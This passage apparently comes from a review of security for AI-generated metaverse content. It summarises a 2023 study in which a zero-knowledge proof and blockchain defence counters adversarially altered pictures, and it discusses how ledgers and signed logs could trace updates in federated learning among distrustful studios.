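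*Blockchain-aided Secure Semantic Communication for AI-Generated Content in Metaverse* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers devices that photograph real places so that a service can build virtual roads from the pictures. An attacker alters an unrelated picture, such as one of a sunflower, until a neural network summarises it in almost the same way as a genuine picture, such as one of a snowy mountain. In the proposed defence, devices transform their pictures in a prescribed way, prove in zero knowledge that they did so, and record the result on a blockchain. In simulations, this reduced the measured similarity between false and genuine pictures by up to 30%.

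The transformation separates the pictures, while the proof and the ledger show only that the device carried it out, not that the camera was pointing at a mountain. The system checks pictures on their way to a generator, not updates to a model, so it offers no evidence about poisoned gradients. Its results are all simulated, which is typical of the field. Dey, Barradas and Hakak (2026), in *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse*, reviewed countermeasures for virtual worlds and found that most were theoretical or untested in real environments.

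A ledger, like provenance records for files, is most useful after someone has found a problem. Five studios that distrust one another could use it to establish who sent which update in which round. An ordinary signed log would do the same job if they all trusted whoever kept it. With secure aggregation, either record would list only masked updates, so the studios would know who took part in a bad round but not which of them sent the harmful update.
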